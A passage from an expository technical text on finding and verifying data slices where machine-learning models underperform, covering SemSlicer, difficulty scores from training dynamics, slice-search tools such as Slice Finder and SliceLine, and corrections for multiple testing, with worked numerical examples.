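Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets, where the correct members of each slice were known, and compared nine setups. The best setup, in which one of the researchers helped write the questions, had an average F1 of 75.9%. The best fully automatic setup reached 71.6%. If precision and recall are both 76%, about a quarter of the texts in the slice don't belong there, and about a quarter of the texts that do belong are missing.

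Results differed widely between slices. The automatic version scored 95.4% on hate-speech tests about Muslims but 29.8% on real online comments about men. Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake and decided that 24 belonged, such as comments on "scripture" that the original annotators had not marked as about Christians. They were judging their own system, so their count may be too high, but it suggests that some apparent errors come from the annotations.

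SemSlicer can still find weak spots when its slices are imperfect. Seven of the 26 true slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's automatic version identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other slice. SemSlicer was less reliable for measuring how weak the slices were. For comments about women, a toxicity classifier was 87.3% accurate on the true slice and 93.5% accurate overall, a gap of 6.2 points. On SemSlicer's version of the slice, the gap was 4.1 points. Four of the five weak slices in that dataset had smaller gaps under SemSlicer, which would be expected if comments that don't belong dilute the slice. A developer could use SemSlicer to decide where to look, but should check the labels before including an accuracy figure or gap in a behaviour description.

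Yang and colleagues estimated that labelling 6,000 comments for one feature would cost $432 with paid annotators, about $1.70 with the automatic version, and $9.56 if a person helped. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the same steps would probably be more accurate now.

### Asking a person about selected examples

A person may recognise a kind of error without being able to write a good criterion for it. In an example from *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 wrongly answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, and wrongly said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person can see that both errors might come from treating cold places as northern, and can then say whether a third error looks similar.

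The method starts with a few examples that a person has labelled as inside or outside the slice. It trains a small classifier on them, using the internal values of a language model as embeddings. It then picks the example the classifier is least certain about, the person labels it, and the method retrains the classifier with the new label included. The aim is for the person to label mostly borderline cases, since the classifier can already handle the obvious ones.

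The researchers tried this on a collection of online comments used to study toxicity, using existing labels in place of the person's answers. A few hundred labels were enough to detect comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. For two slices based on readers' reactions, "disagree" and "sad", accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments that readers disagree with can be about anything, so they are less likely to share words than comments about Christians.

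A different set-up did better on "disagree", reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. But accuracy can be high simply because most comments are outside the slice. If 10% of the comments were in it, a program that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate without finding any of them. An accuracy of 85.8% beats always guessing the more common answer only if the slice contains between 14.2% and 85.8% of the comments. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* does not report this share, so the result does not show that the classifier can find the slice. Precision and recall would have shown whether it can.

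The 85.8% may also overstate performance, because it is the best test result among several configurations. It came from a neural network that needed careful tuning, while a simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. There is better evidence that choosing uncertain examples gave higher accuracy on "disagree" than choosing the same number at random. This shows that the method makes better use of labels, but not that 250 labels are enough.

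### Deciding that a feature matters

SemSlicer and active slice discovery automate much of the work of applying a feature, but a person still decides which feature to apply. SemSlicer needs a written criterion, and the experiments on active slice discovery used slices that the dataset's creators had already defined. Language models can also propose features for groups that an algorithm has found, and statistical checks can remove those whose gaps may be due to chance. But statistical checks cannot determine which groups a team should prioritize, the question that caused the most discussion in Madaio and colleagues' workshops.

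People may also discover what they want only after seeing the wrong slice. Yang and colleagues tried SemSlicer with a researcher studying which people's moral judgements language models agree with. They prepared slices of texts about gender, age and four other subjects. The researcher saw that many texts in the gender slice merely contained words like "she", and realised that the relevant feature was an imbalance of power between the people described. SemSlicer then produced three new slices in seven minutes. In texts about power imbalances related to age, the model agreed most with millennials and much less with people over 40, a pattern the researcher had not seen in the dataset as a whole.

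## Grouping examples by outlier status, difficulty and training record

Developers who don't know which features matter can still rank examples by how difficult they are for the model. Researchers have devised many difficulty scores, based on the training record, the network's internal layers or a comparison of several networks. Developers score every example and group the highest-scoring ones, but these may score high for different reasons.

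### Scores from the training record

A network usually trains on the same examples many times, and each pass through them is an *epoch*. After each epoch, the developer can save the probability the network gives to each example's label, as recorded in the dataset. The table shows these probabilities for three invented examples over five epochs.

| Example | Probability of the recorded label | Mean | Spread | Forgetting events |
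|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Hard | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

The mean and spread are the two numbers that Swayamdipta and colleagues use in *Dataset Cartography*. If p₁ to p_E are the probabilities over E epochs, then:

mean μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) ÷ E

spread σ = √(((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²) ÷ E)

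For the ambiguous example, the probabilities add up to 2.6, so the mean is 0.52. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.388, and the square root of 0.388 ÷ 5 is 0.28.

Swayamdipta and colleagues plot every training example by these two numbers. They call an example "easy to learn" if its mean is high and its spread is low, "hard to learn" if both are low, and "ambiguous" if its spread is high. These names describe the network's behaviour, so a person may find a "hard to learn" example easy. In all four language datasets they mapped, most examples were "easy to learn".

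In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) look only at whether each answer was right. A *forgetting event* happens when the network classifies an example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. With two possible labels, the network is correct whenever it gives the right label a probability above 0.5, so the ambiguous example has two forgetting events, when that probability drops from 0.8 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 0.4. The hard example has none, because the network never got it right. A simple count would rank it the same as the easy example, so Toneva and colleagues treat examples the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often.

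They trained each network five times from different random starting points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training examples had no forgetting events in any of the five runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, only 31.3% had none. The photographs without forgetting events tended to be obvious, such as a plane in a clear sky, while those with the most included a truck on a brown background. To see how many events could arise by chance, they changed a network in random directions during training. This caused at most two events per example, and usually fewer than one.

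Other scores use the network's raw outputs or its sensitivity to the input. One measure that *infoVerse* (2023) reviews, the area under the margin, is the network's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest raw score for any other label, summed over all epochs. A large negative total means that the network repeatedly scored another label above the recorded one.

In *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020), Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker measure how much the network's response to each part of a picture changes during training. At several points in training, they calculate each pixel's *gradient*, which is how strongly a small change to that pixel would affect the score for the label. They then calculate the variance of each pixel's gradient over training and average these variances across the picture.

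Suppose a picture had only two pixels, and at four points in training the first had gradients of 1, 3, 1, 3 and the second had 2, 2, 2, 2. The variances are 1 and 0, so the picture's score is their average, 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues compare this score with those of other pictures in the same class, because some classes have higher variance overall. If the class averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the picture is two standard deviations above average, so it counts as unusually hard for its class.

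### Scores from layers and from several networks

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new embedding. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure how many layers the network needs before its answer is settled. They call this number the *prediction depth* and find it as follows:

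1. After each layer, they find the 30 training examples whose embeddings are closest to that of the example in question.
2. These 30 neighbours vote on the label.
3. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every later vote agrees with the network's final answer.

For example, if the final answer is "cat" and the votes from layer 0 (the raw picture) to layer 5 are "dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat", the depth is 3. The "cat" vote at layer 1 doesn't count because the vote at layer 2 is "dog".

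On four image datasets, networks classified pictures with a low prediction depth correctly more often, and their predictions for these pictures tended to stabilise earlier in training. A developer can calculate prediction depth for a new photograph because, unlike mean confidence in the recorded label, it doesn't require a label.

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, deliberately don't define an outlier in advance. They compare five ways of measuring how well a dataset represents an example:

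- They look for the smallest change to the picture that makes the network switch labels. Outliers need less of a change.
- They continue training the network on different data and measure how much its output for the example shifts.
- They train several networks of different sizes and measure how much their outputs differ, averaged over all pairs of networks.
- They average the highest probability that each of these networks gives to any label.
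- They train networks under different strengths of *differential privacy*, which adds noise so that no single example can affect the result much. They record the strongest privacy setting at which the networks still reliably classify the example.

The five measures were strongly correlated on four image datasets, which suggests they capture something in common. The researchers also tried ranking examples by when a network learned them, but dropped this measure because the order differed between network architectures.

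Examples on which the measures disagree can form more specific groups. Some items in a clothing dataset were labelled "shirt" but looked like dresses. The networks were confident about them, but a small change to the picture could change the prediction, and networks trained with strong privacy got them wrong. Carlini and colleagues call these examples "memorised exceptions", since a network can only get them right by learning them individually. Other examples did badly only on the privacy measure. Among the handwritten 1s in MNIST, this group included every 1 with serifs, the small strokes at the ends of a line. "Handwritten 1s with serifs" is a coherent group that is easy to understand, but someone had to look at the pictures to name it.

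### Why an example is hard

The hard example in the table, with probabilities around 0.05, could be hard for at least three reasons. Its recorded label may be wrong while the network keeps giving the right answer. It may be rare, with too few similar examples for the network to learn from. Or it may be ambiguous, like a blurred photograph that could show either a cat or a dog. (Swayamdipta and colleagues use "ambiguous" differently, for examples whose probability fluctuates during training.) A developer would correct a wrong label, collect more examples of a rare kind, and perhaps accept errors on a blurred photograph.

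Wrong labels are the best-studied of these causes. In one item from WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a missing name, Amy's handwriting is neat and Cynthia's is sloppy, but the careless one is wrongly recorded as Amy. To find such mistakes, Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately changed 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained the network, and trained a simple error detector on the mean probabilities of the changed and unchanged examples. They then applied the detector to the original datasets and relabelled a sample by hand, without seeing the recorded labels.

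In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 76% of the sampled examples that the detector had flagged were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of those it had not flagged. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%, but these are harder to interpret because the paper reports that the detector flagged only 31 examples and that the researchers sampled 50. The SNLI result is good evidence that a low mean probability helps find labelling problems. The result doesn't separate wrong labels from ambiguous examples, because the researchers counted both as successes. People also tended to disagree more about SNLI examples with a low mean probability.

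Baldock and colleagues separate types of difficulty by measuring each example's prediction depth twice, once when it is in the training data and once when it is held out. They trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each time holding out a random tenth of the examples. The next table lists their four types and the birds that illustrate each.

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Type | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
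| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another class | Birds flying in a blue sky, which look like planes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds |

Mislabelled pictures fall in the same group as the flying birds. When such a picture is held out of training, the network quickly settles on a label other than the recorded one, but when it is included, the network has difficulty connecting it with other pictures that share its recorded label.

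For the 100 pictures that best fitted the ostrich type, the neighbours' vote at a middle layer was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time. This gain would not carry over directly to new pictures, because the researchers chose the 100 partly for how few layers the network needed to connect them with their recorded labels in training. A middle layer was therefore likely to do well on them. Blurred photographs and rare birds can both have a high depth each time, so the last row combines two of the causes that a developer most needs to separate.

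### Learning on one half and forgetting on the other

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) separate some of these causes with a second stage of training. They split the training data in half and train a network on the first half until it gets every example right. They then continue training on the second half only, while checking the network's answers on the first. A first-half example's *second-split forgetting time* is the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

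The network should quickly forget mislabelled examples. If the first half contains a cat labelled "dog", the second half has many correctly labelled cats, and training on them pushes the network back towards "cat". For a rare animal, the second half has few or no similar pictures, so little in it pushes the network away from what it learned. Maini and colleagues call an example "complex" if its whole group is hard to learn but not rare. The second half has more examples from that group, so the network keeps training on them.

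Their experiments support the claim about wrong labels. When they changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, the network learned many of these examples as early as correctly labelled ones, but forgot them much sooner. The next table gives the AUC of several scores for detecting the changed labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
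| Epoch of learning in the first half | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs with a correct answer | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in the recorded label, totalled over epochs | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that second-split forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset. Confidence, which needs only one stage of training, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, and the number of correct epochs did better on CIFAR-100. The combination of learning and forgetting times was best or joint best on all five datasets.

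Counting forgetting events did worse than chance at finding mislabelled examples in CIFAR-100. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network often learned these examples too late in training to have much time to forget them. Toneva and colleagues, by contrast, had randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and found that the examples with the most forgetting events were mislabelled. Training length may explain the difference, because Maini and colleagues stopped training soon after the network got everything right. Developers who use forgetting events to look for label errors therefore need to check how well the method works with their own training schedule.

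The evidence on rare examples is weaker. Maini and colleagues built a dataset in which some kinds of picture had 500 examples and others as few as 32. The network learned the rarer kinds later, but forgetting time had little relation to rarity. Rare examples differed clearly from complex ones only in artificial data. In real photographs, an example learned late and forgotten slowly is probably not mislabelled, but it could be either rare or complex.

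The distinction still matters for cleaning data. When the training labels contained errors, removing the examples that the network forgot first made it more accurate on new pictures. Removing the examples it learned last did little better than removing random ones, probably because many of the late-learned examples were correctly labelled and useful. The method depends on the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. With a very low rate in the second stage, the network can learn the new half without forgetting the old half.

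### Comparing with examples of a known kind

Siddiqui and colleagues' *Metadata Archaeology* takes a more direct approach by matching an example's history of loss to the histories of known kinds of example. A common measure of loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. By this measure, the invented hard example has losses of 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.5 and 3.0.

Suppose a developer deliberately mislabels some pictures, and their average losses over five epochs are 3.1, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8. Rare but correctly labelled pictures average 3.0, 2.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. To compare two histories, the developer subtracts them epoch by epoch, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The hard example's distance is about 0.7 from the mislabelled set and 4.0 from the rare set, so "mislabelled" is the better match. The two sets have nearly the same average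 loss in the first epoch and diverge only as the network learns the rare pictures.

This method can only return the kinds of example that someone included. If the developer has no set of blurred pictures, the method will still assign a blurred picture to one of the other sets. The sets may also differ from real cases. Random label changes can label a frog as a truck, whereas people are more likely to confuse a cat with a small dog. Scores that detect random changes well may miss these more natural mistakes, a problem that also affects the tests by Toneva and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues.

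Seedat, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *TRIAGE*, compare these methods by what they need from a model. The mean and spread need a probability for each label, forgetting times need a right or wrong answer, and *Metadata Archaeology* needs only a loss, so it can also work for models that predict a number, such as a house price. However, they warn that two examples may have similarly high losses for different reasons. Their own method sorts such examples by whether the model's prediction is too high or too low. Knowing that the model usually overestimates the prices of certain houses would be useful to a buyer, even without knowing the cause, if someone could say which houses they were.

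Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) report in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* that researchers had tested difficulty scores only on particular kinds of difficulty, and often only by looking at a few examples or at the effect on a model's accuracy. They built a common test for 13 methods and eight kinds of difficulty and concluded that such methods need more comprehensive evaluation. Finding one kind of difficulty, such as random label errors, does not show that a score can find another, such as rare examples.

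### Whether difficulty belongs to the example

A score would be of little use for describing a group if training the same network again produced a different group. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) tested whether this happens, using 2,064 retinal scans in seven classes and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained two networks, ResNet-18, which detects local patterns in an image, and DeiT-Small, a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image. Both had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs.

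After every epoch, Daga and Ramu recorded whether the network classified each training image correctly. They used this record to estimate how quickly the network forgot each image, and took that rate as the image's difficulty score. For each network and dataset, they ran the training ten times on the same images, with different random starting values and image orders. They then compared the difficulty rankings from all 45 pairs of runs, using a rank correlation (about 0 for unrelated rankings).

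| Comparison | Retinal scans | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of ResNet-18 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Two runs of DeiT-Small | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| One run of each | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The first version of the paper reported a correlation of about 0.01 between runs and concluded that difficulty was not a property of the image. The low correlation came from a mistake in the analysis. Each run used a different random selection of training images, but Daga and Ramu matched images by their position in the list, so they were mostly comparing different images. When they matched images by file name instead, the correlations for the same runs rose to between 0.35 and 0.53.

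The networks also agreed on the hardest images more often than chance would predict. On the retinal scans, about 45% of the hardest tenth for one network were also in the hardest tenth for the other, and on the birds about 25%. Chance alone would give 10%. (The paper reports this as the Jaccard index, the number of shared images divided by the number in either group: 0.294 and 0.143, against 0.053 by chance.)

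DeiT-Small usually stopped training much earlier than ResNet-18, which could have made the two networks look more different than they are. Daga and Ramu therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of epochs for both, and the gap remained. In the bird comparison, the networks also processed different numbers of images at a time, which could explain some of the gap.

The forgetting rate is a poor description of how the network's answers changed during training. The formula assumes that the chance of a correct answer falls steadily after the network first learns an image, but fewer than 1% of images followed this pattern. More than half were never forgotten. When the network forgot an image, it had roughly a 47% to 70% chance of getting it right again in the next epoch. The forgetting rate mainly shows whether the network ever forgot an image, which a count of forgetting events would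 show more simply.

### How much of the score is stable

If each score is the sum of a part that stays the same in every run and a random part that changes, the correlation between two runs equals the stable part's share of the variance. A correlation of 0.37 to 0.59 would then mean that 37% to 59% of the variation in Daga and Ramu's scores is stable, and the rest comes from chance events in one run.

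Averaging over several runs reduces the random part. If two single runs have a correlation of r, two averages of k runs each should have a correlation of:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Measurements by Toneva and colleagues agree with this formula. Their counts of forgetting events on CIFAR-10 correlated at 0.892 between single runs. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.976 between two sets of five runs, which matches what they measured. Averaging five runs should raise the lowest of Daga and Ramu's correlations from 0.37 to about 0.75. A developer who plans to publish a list of hard examples, or have people describe them, should therefore train the network several times if possible.

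Averaging over runs doesn't remove differences between network designs. A standard correction for randomness divides the correlation between the two designs by the square root of the product of their own run-to-run correlations. This gives 0.30 ÷ √(0.45 × 0.59), or about 0.6, for the retinal scans and about 0.5 for the birds. These rough estimates suggest that the two networks would differ substantially in which images are hard for them, even after many runs. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the network as well as the example, so evidence from one network isn't enough to call a scan hard in general.

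Correlations reported in other studies vary widely. Toneva and colleagues' 0.89 is much higher than Daga and Ramu's 0.37 to 0.56 for the same kind of count. Swayamdipta and colleagues report an average of at least 0.75 for mean and spread on WinoGrande. Maini and colleagues report 0.81 between runs and 0.63 between architectures for forgetting time, but only 0.52 between runs for learning time. The studies use different data, networks and types of correlation, so these figures can't be used to rank the scores. Daga and Ramu's networks had also already been trained on other images, whereas Toneva and colleagues started from scratch. Prior training can't fully explain the lower correlations, because Swayamdipta and colleagues found higher ones with a network that had also been trained beforehand.

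Even a fairly stable score may not help to train a better model. Daga and Ramu tried showing the network images more often when, judging by the images' scores, it was about to forget them. At the strongest setting, the most favoured image was 28 times as likely to be shown as the least favoured. They also tried ordering images from easy to hard and from hard to easy. None of these methods significantly improved on choosing images uniformly at random in 48 comparisons, after correction for the number of tests.

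With only three runs per method, the experiment could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about four percentage points or more, so it is evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one. A plausible reason for the result is the high chance of relearning, since the network usually recovers without extra practice.

Results for whole classes may be more useful than results for single images when explaining a model to people. The species that ResNet-18 forgot most included the California gull and the warbling vireo, which closely resemble other species in the dataset. The species it forgot least were distinctive birds such as the blue jay. "The model has trouble with birds that look alike" would be an understandable explanation, but Daga and Ramu did not measure how alike the species were. They did test whether rare classes were harder and found no relationship. In the retinal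 data, the network forgot the smallest class, which had about 19 training images, least.

### Difficulty for language models

Researchers can measure how difficult a question is for a language model by having the model answer it several times. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies training in which a program checks the model's answers. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the paper calls a problem hard if every attempt fails, medium if only some succeed, and easy if all succeed.

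These categories can change by chance. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem each time, it will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and the problem will count as hard. A problem it solves 95% of the time will count as medium about a third of the time. More attempts make the estimate steadier. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

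1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers in 16 attempts, the estimated chance of solving the problem at least once in 8 attempts is 1 − 3,003 ÷ 12,870, or 77%.

This measure needs no training record, so outsiders can apply it to a model whose training they can't observe. But it has the same limitation as the scores for images. A list of problems that the model failed eight times may mix hard mathematics with badly worded questions and wrong answer keys, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

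### What "hard" and "unusual" tell a non-expert

People without technical training can often recognise an unusual picture, at least of digits, clothes and everyday objects. Carlini and colleagues had 400 online workers judge more than 100,000 images, nine at a time. The workers mostly chose outliers as the worst examples of a class and well-represented pictures as the best, in line with the five measures. When 50 workers saw the same sets of nine, they agreed on the worst picture 80% of the time but on the best only 27% of the time, where chance would give 11%. The workers judged only the pictures, so the study doesn't show that they could predict the model's mistakes.

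Labelling an input "hard" can be useful, even without describing what makes it hard, if the label leads to an action. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) save copies of a network during training and run each new input through all of them. If copies from late in training still disagree with the finished network, the system declines to answer. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1%, the system could answer for 86.4% of the test pictures, compared with 79.1% when it instead declined whenever the finished network's confidence was low.

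A hospital could send the declined scans to a doctor, and the patient would benefit without knowing what those scans had in common. The method works for new inputs because it doesn't need a label. Forgetting events and the mean probability of the recorded label both require one, so they can't be used to warn a user about a photograph they have just taken.

A warning about one photograph still doesn't tell its owner how to take a better one, or whether the next will have the same problem. To find that out, someone has to look at the hard examples together. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from planes, the pictures it forgot earliest included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. These pictures suggest a warning anyone can understand, such as "it may confuse a horse with a plane when the background is blue". But a few pictures are only a reason to suspect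 the background. Before using the warning as a behaviour description, the developer would have to count the network's errors on held-out horses with and without a blue background.

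## Searching combinations of named features without reporting chance patterns

Once every example is labelled with its features, a computer can measure the model on every combination of them. Suppose each photograph of a road sign has 20 yes/no features, such as "snow" and "dusk". A slice can require a feature to be present or absent, so there are 20 × 2 = 40 slices with one condition. There are 190 pairs of features, each with 4 combinations of present and absent, which gives 760 slices with two conditions. The 1,140 sets of three features have 8 combinations each, which gives 9,120 more. In total, there are 9,920 slices with up to three conditions.

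If none of these features were related to the model's errors, and every test were exact, about 500 of the 9,920 slices would still appear significant at the 5% level. The slices also overlap, so false alarms tend to cluster. If the model happened to do badly on the snow photographs in the sample, it would probably also do badly on "snow at dusk" and "snow without glare", and a developer could mistake one chance result for three separate findings.

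### Searching from general to specific

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, a tool that looks for large slices with few conditions on which a model does badly. It compares the model's average loss on a slice with its average loss on all other examples, using two numbers:

effect size = √2 × (difference in average loss) ÷ √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

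t = (difference in average loss) ÷ √(variance in the slice ÷ slice size + variance elsewhere ÷ number of other examples)

The invented classifier gets 30 of 50 snow photographs right and 870 of 950 others. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average losses are 0.40 and 0.084. The effect size is about 0.79, and by a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is large. The t value is about 4.5, far more than chance would usually produce in a single test. With ten times as many photographs and the same error rates, the effect size would stay the same but t would rise to about 14. A large dataset can therefore make a trivial difference statistically significant, so Slice Finder requires both the effect size and t to be high.

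The search works in these steps:

1. The developer sets a minimum effect size and the number of slices wanted.
2. Slice Finder calculates the effect size of every slice with one condition.
3. It sorts the slices that reach the minimum, with the largest slices first, and tests them for significance in that order.
4. It reports the significant ones and adds one more condition to each of the others.
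5. It repeats the process with the new slices until it has found enough or none are left.

Slice Finder does not add conditions to a slice it has already reported, because a narrower version would be smaller and harder to read. Chung and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The top slices were married people (14,065 of about 30,000), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), so all three report nearly the same finding. They also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data into separate parts. Two of its top five slices had only seven and five people.

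A search that stops at the first bad slice can miss a worse one inside it. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduced DivExplorer, which instead calculates the difference in error rate between each slice above a minimum size and the whole dataset. The researchers compared DivExplorer with Slice Finder on artificial data in which a classifier made errors only when three features were all 0 or all 1. DivExplorer ranked those two slices first. Slice Finder stopped at the six two-condition slices that contain them, but it found the right two after the researchers raised the minimum effect size.

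A complete search returns a long list of slices. On census data, DivExplorer produced 4,534, but only 40 remained after removing those in which at least one condition changed the difference by five percentage points or less. DivExplorer also gives each slice a t value, but Pastor and colleagues describe no correction for the number of slices.

The difference between the tools affected what people learned in a small study with 35 computer science students. The researchers had corrupted the training labels for people over 45 charged with a misdemeanour. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% identified this group fully or partly. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's results named only the age or only the charge.

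### Skipping slices that cannot score well

A complete search is practical only if the computer can rule out most slices without measuring them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, do this by giving each slice a single score:

score = α × (slice error ÷ overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of examples ÷ slice size − 1)

"Error" here is the average error per example. The first part raises the score for a high error rate, the second lowers it for a small slice, and the developer chooses α to balance them. The classifier's error rate in snow is four times its overall rate, and snow photographs are a twentieth of the data. With α = 0.95, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, snow scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.9. With α = 0.5, it scores −8, and SliceLine would not report it, because it reports only slices with positive scores.

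Under Sagadeeva and Boehm's formula with α = 0.5, doubling a slice's error rate and halving its size doubles its score. They say the score stays the same, but that is true only when the score is zero.

SliceLine starts with one condition and adds one at a time. Before measuring a new slice, it calculates the highest score the slice could have. "Snow at dusk" can't contain more photographs than "snow", or more errors. The snow photographs include 20 errors, and by default a slice must have at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is more. The highest score would come from a slice of 32 photographs that included all 20 errors, which would score about 3.5. If the developer asked for four slices and SliceLine already has four with higher scores, it can skip "snow at dusk" and every narrower slice inside it. It also skips slices that are certain to be too small or can't have a positive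 score.

These bounds never exclude a slice that belongs in the final list, so a full search is certain to find the highest-scoring slices. SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search combinations of up to three conditions in a census dataset of 32,561 people. Searching combinations of up to six conditions in 192 million online advertising records took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies the same search to image models, with conditions such as a person's gender and how much of the subject is hidden.

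However, the score contains no test for chance. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because slices must have a minimum size, the list of results is short, and a person inspects the results with the help of statistical tests. The minimum size alone is weak protection. Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 photographs wrong, regardless of what they show. About three in every thousand random groups of 32 would include nine or more errors, enough for a positive score at α = 0.95. A search through thousands of such slices would find several, and SliceLine would rank the most extreme first.

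### Allowing for the number of tests

A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature has nothing to do with the errors. One way to calculate it is a *permutation test*, which reassigns the feature's labels in every possible way. Suppose four of ten photographs show snow and the model makes three errors, all on snow photographs. There are 210 ways to choose which four photographs are labelled "snow", and seven of them include all three errors. No other choice gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 7 ÷ 210, or about 0.03. With larger datasets, a computer can use a random sample of reassignments. The test assumes that the examples are interchangeable. This assumption fails if, for example, many of the photographs come from one street.

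When a search runs many tests, a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence of a real pattern. Eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With 9,920 slices, each slice would need a p-value below about 0.000005. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025), about models that predict the time until an event, warns that this correction may be too strict when a search produces hundreds of candidates.

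Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the less strict goal of limiting the expected share of false findings among all those reported. Their procedure ranks the p-values of L tests from smallest to largest. For a chosen limit q, it finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most q × r ÷ L, and accepts every result up to that rank.

Suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.034, 0.037 and six above 0.10, and q is 10%. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is above its limit, but the fourth is below its limit, so the procedure accepts all four. Bonferroni, with the same 10%, would accept only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires valid p-values and holds only for some kinds of dependence between tests, which needs checking when slices overlap.

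Slice Finder uses another method, *alpha-investing*, because the number of slices it will test may not be fixed in advance. Alpha-investing starts with a small budget for false alarms, spends some on each test and earns more with each significant result. Chung and colleagues risk the whole budget on every test, so one early non-significant result can leave nothing for later slices. They therefore test large slices with large effects first.

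A simpler check is to measure the most promising slices again on held-out data. Chance patterns tend to shrink there, but some can still pass. If 40 chance patterns are each tested on the held-out data at the 5% level, about two will pass.

A developer can also run the whole search on data with no real patterns, so that anything it finds is false. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) does this 1,000 times for groups of surgical patients and compares the findings from the real data with the false ones. A slice can also have a high error rate because the grouping is noisy, so *GH-ESD* proposes checking whether errors become more common as examples fit the description better. For example, if snow is the problem, a classifier should do worse in heavy snow than in light snow.

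### Using shuffled features to set a threshold

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine shuffling and held-out data in a procedure called JANUS. It doesn't search for combinations itself. A person or another program has to supply a list of yes/no features, and must fix the list before seeing the errors in the audit. JANUS then works as follows:

1. It splits the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set.
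2. For each feature, it calculates the performance gap on the discovery set, with the examples that lack the feature as the comparison set.
3. It picks a feature at random and shuffles its yes/no labels among the examples. The result is a *decoy*, a feature with the same number of "yes" labels but no real connection to the errors. JANUS makes 100 or 200 of these and calculates their gaps too.
4. It uses the decoys to choose a threshold and keeps the real features whose gaps reach it, in either direction.
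5. It measures the remaining features on the held-out set. It confirms a feature if both groups have enough examples, the gap is in the same direction and it is at least ten percentage points.

To choose the threshold, JANUS estimates what share of the features that pass would be false:

estimated false share = (real features ÷ decoys) × (decoys that pass) ÷ (real features that pass)

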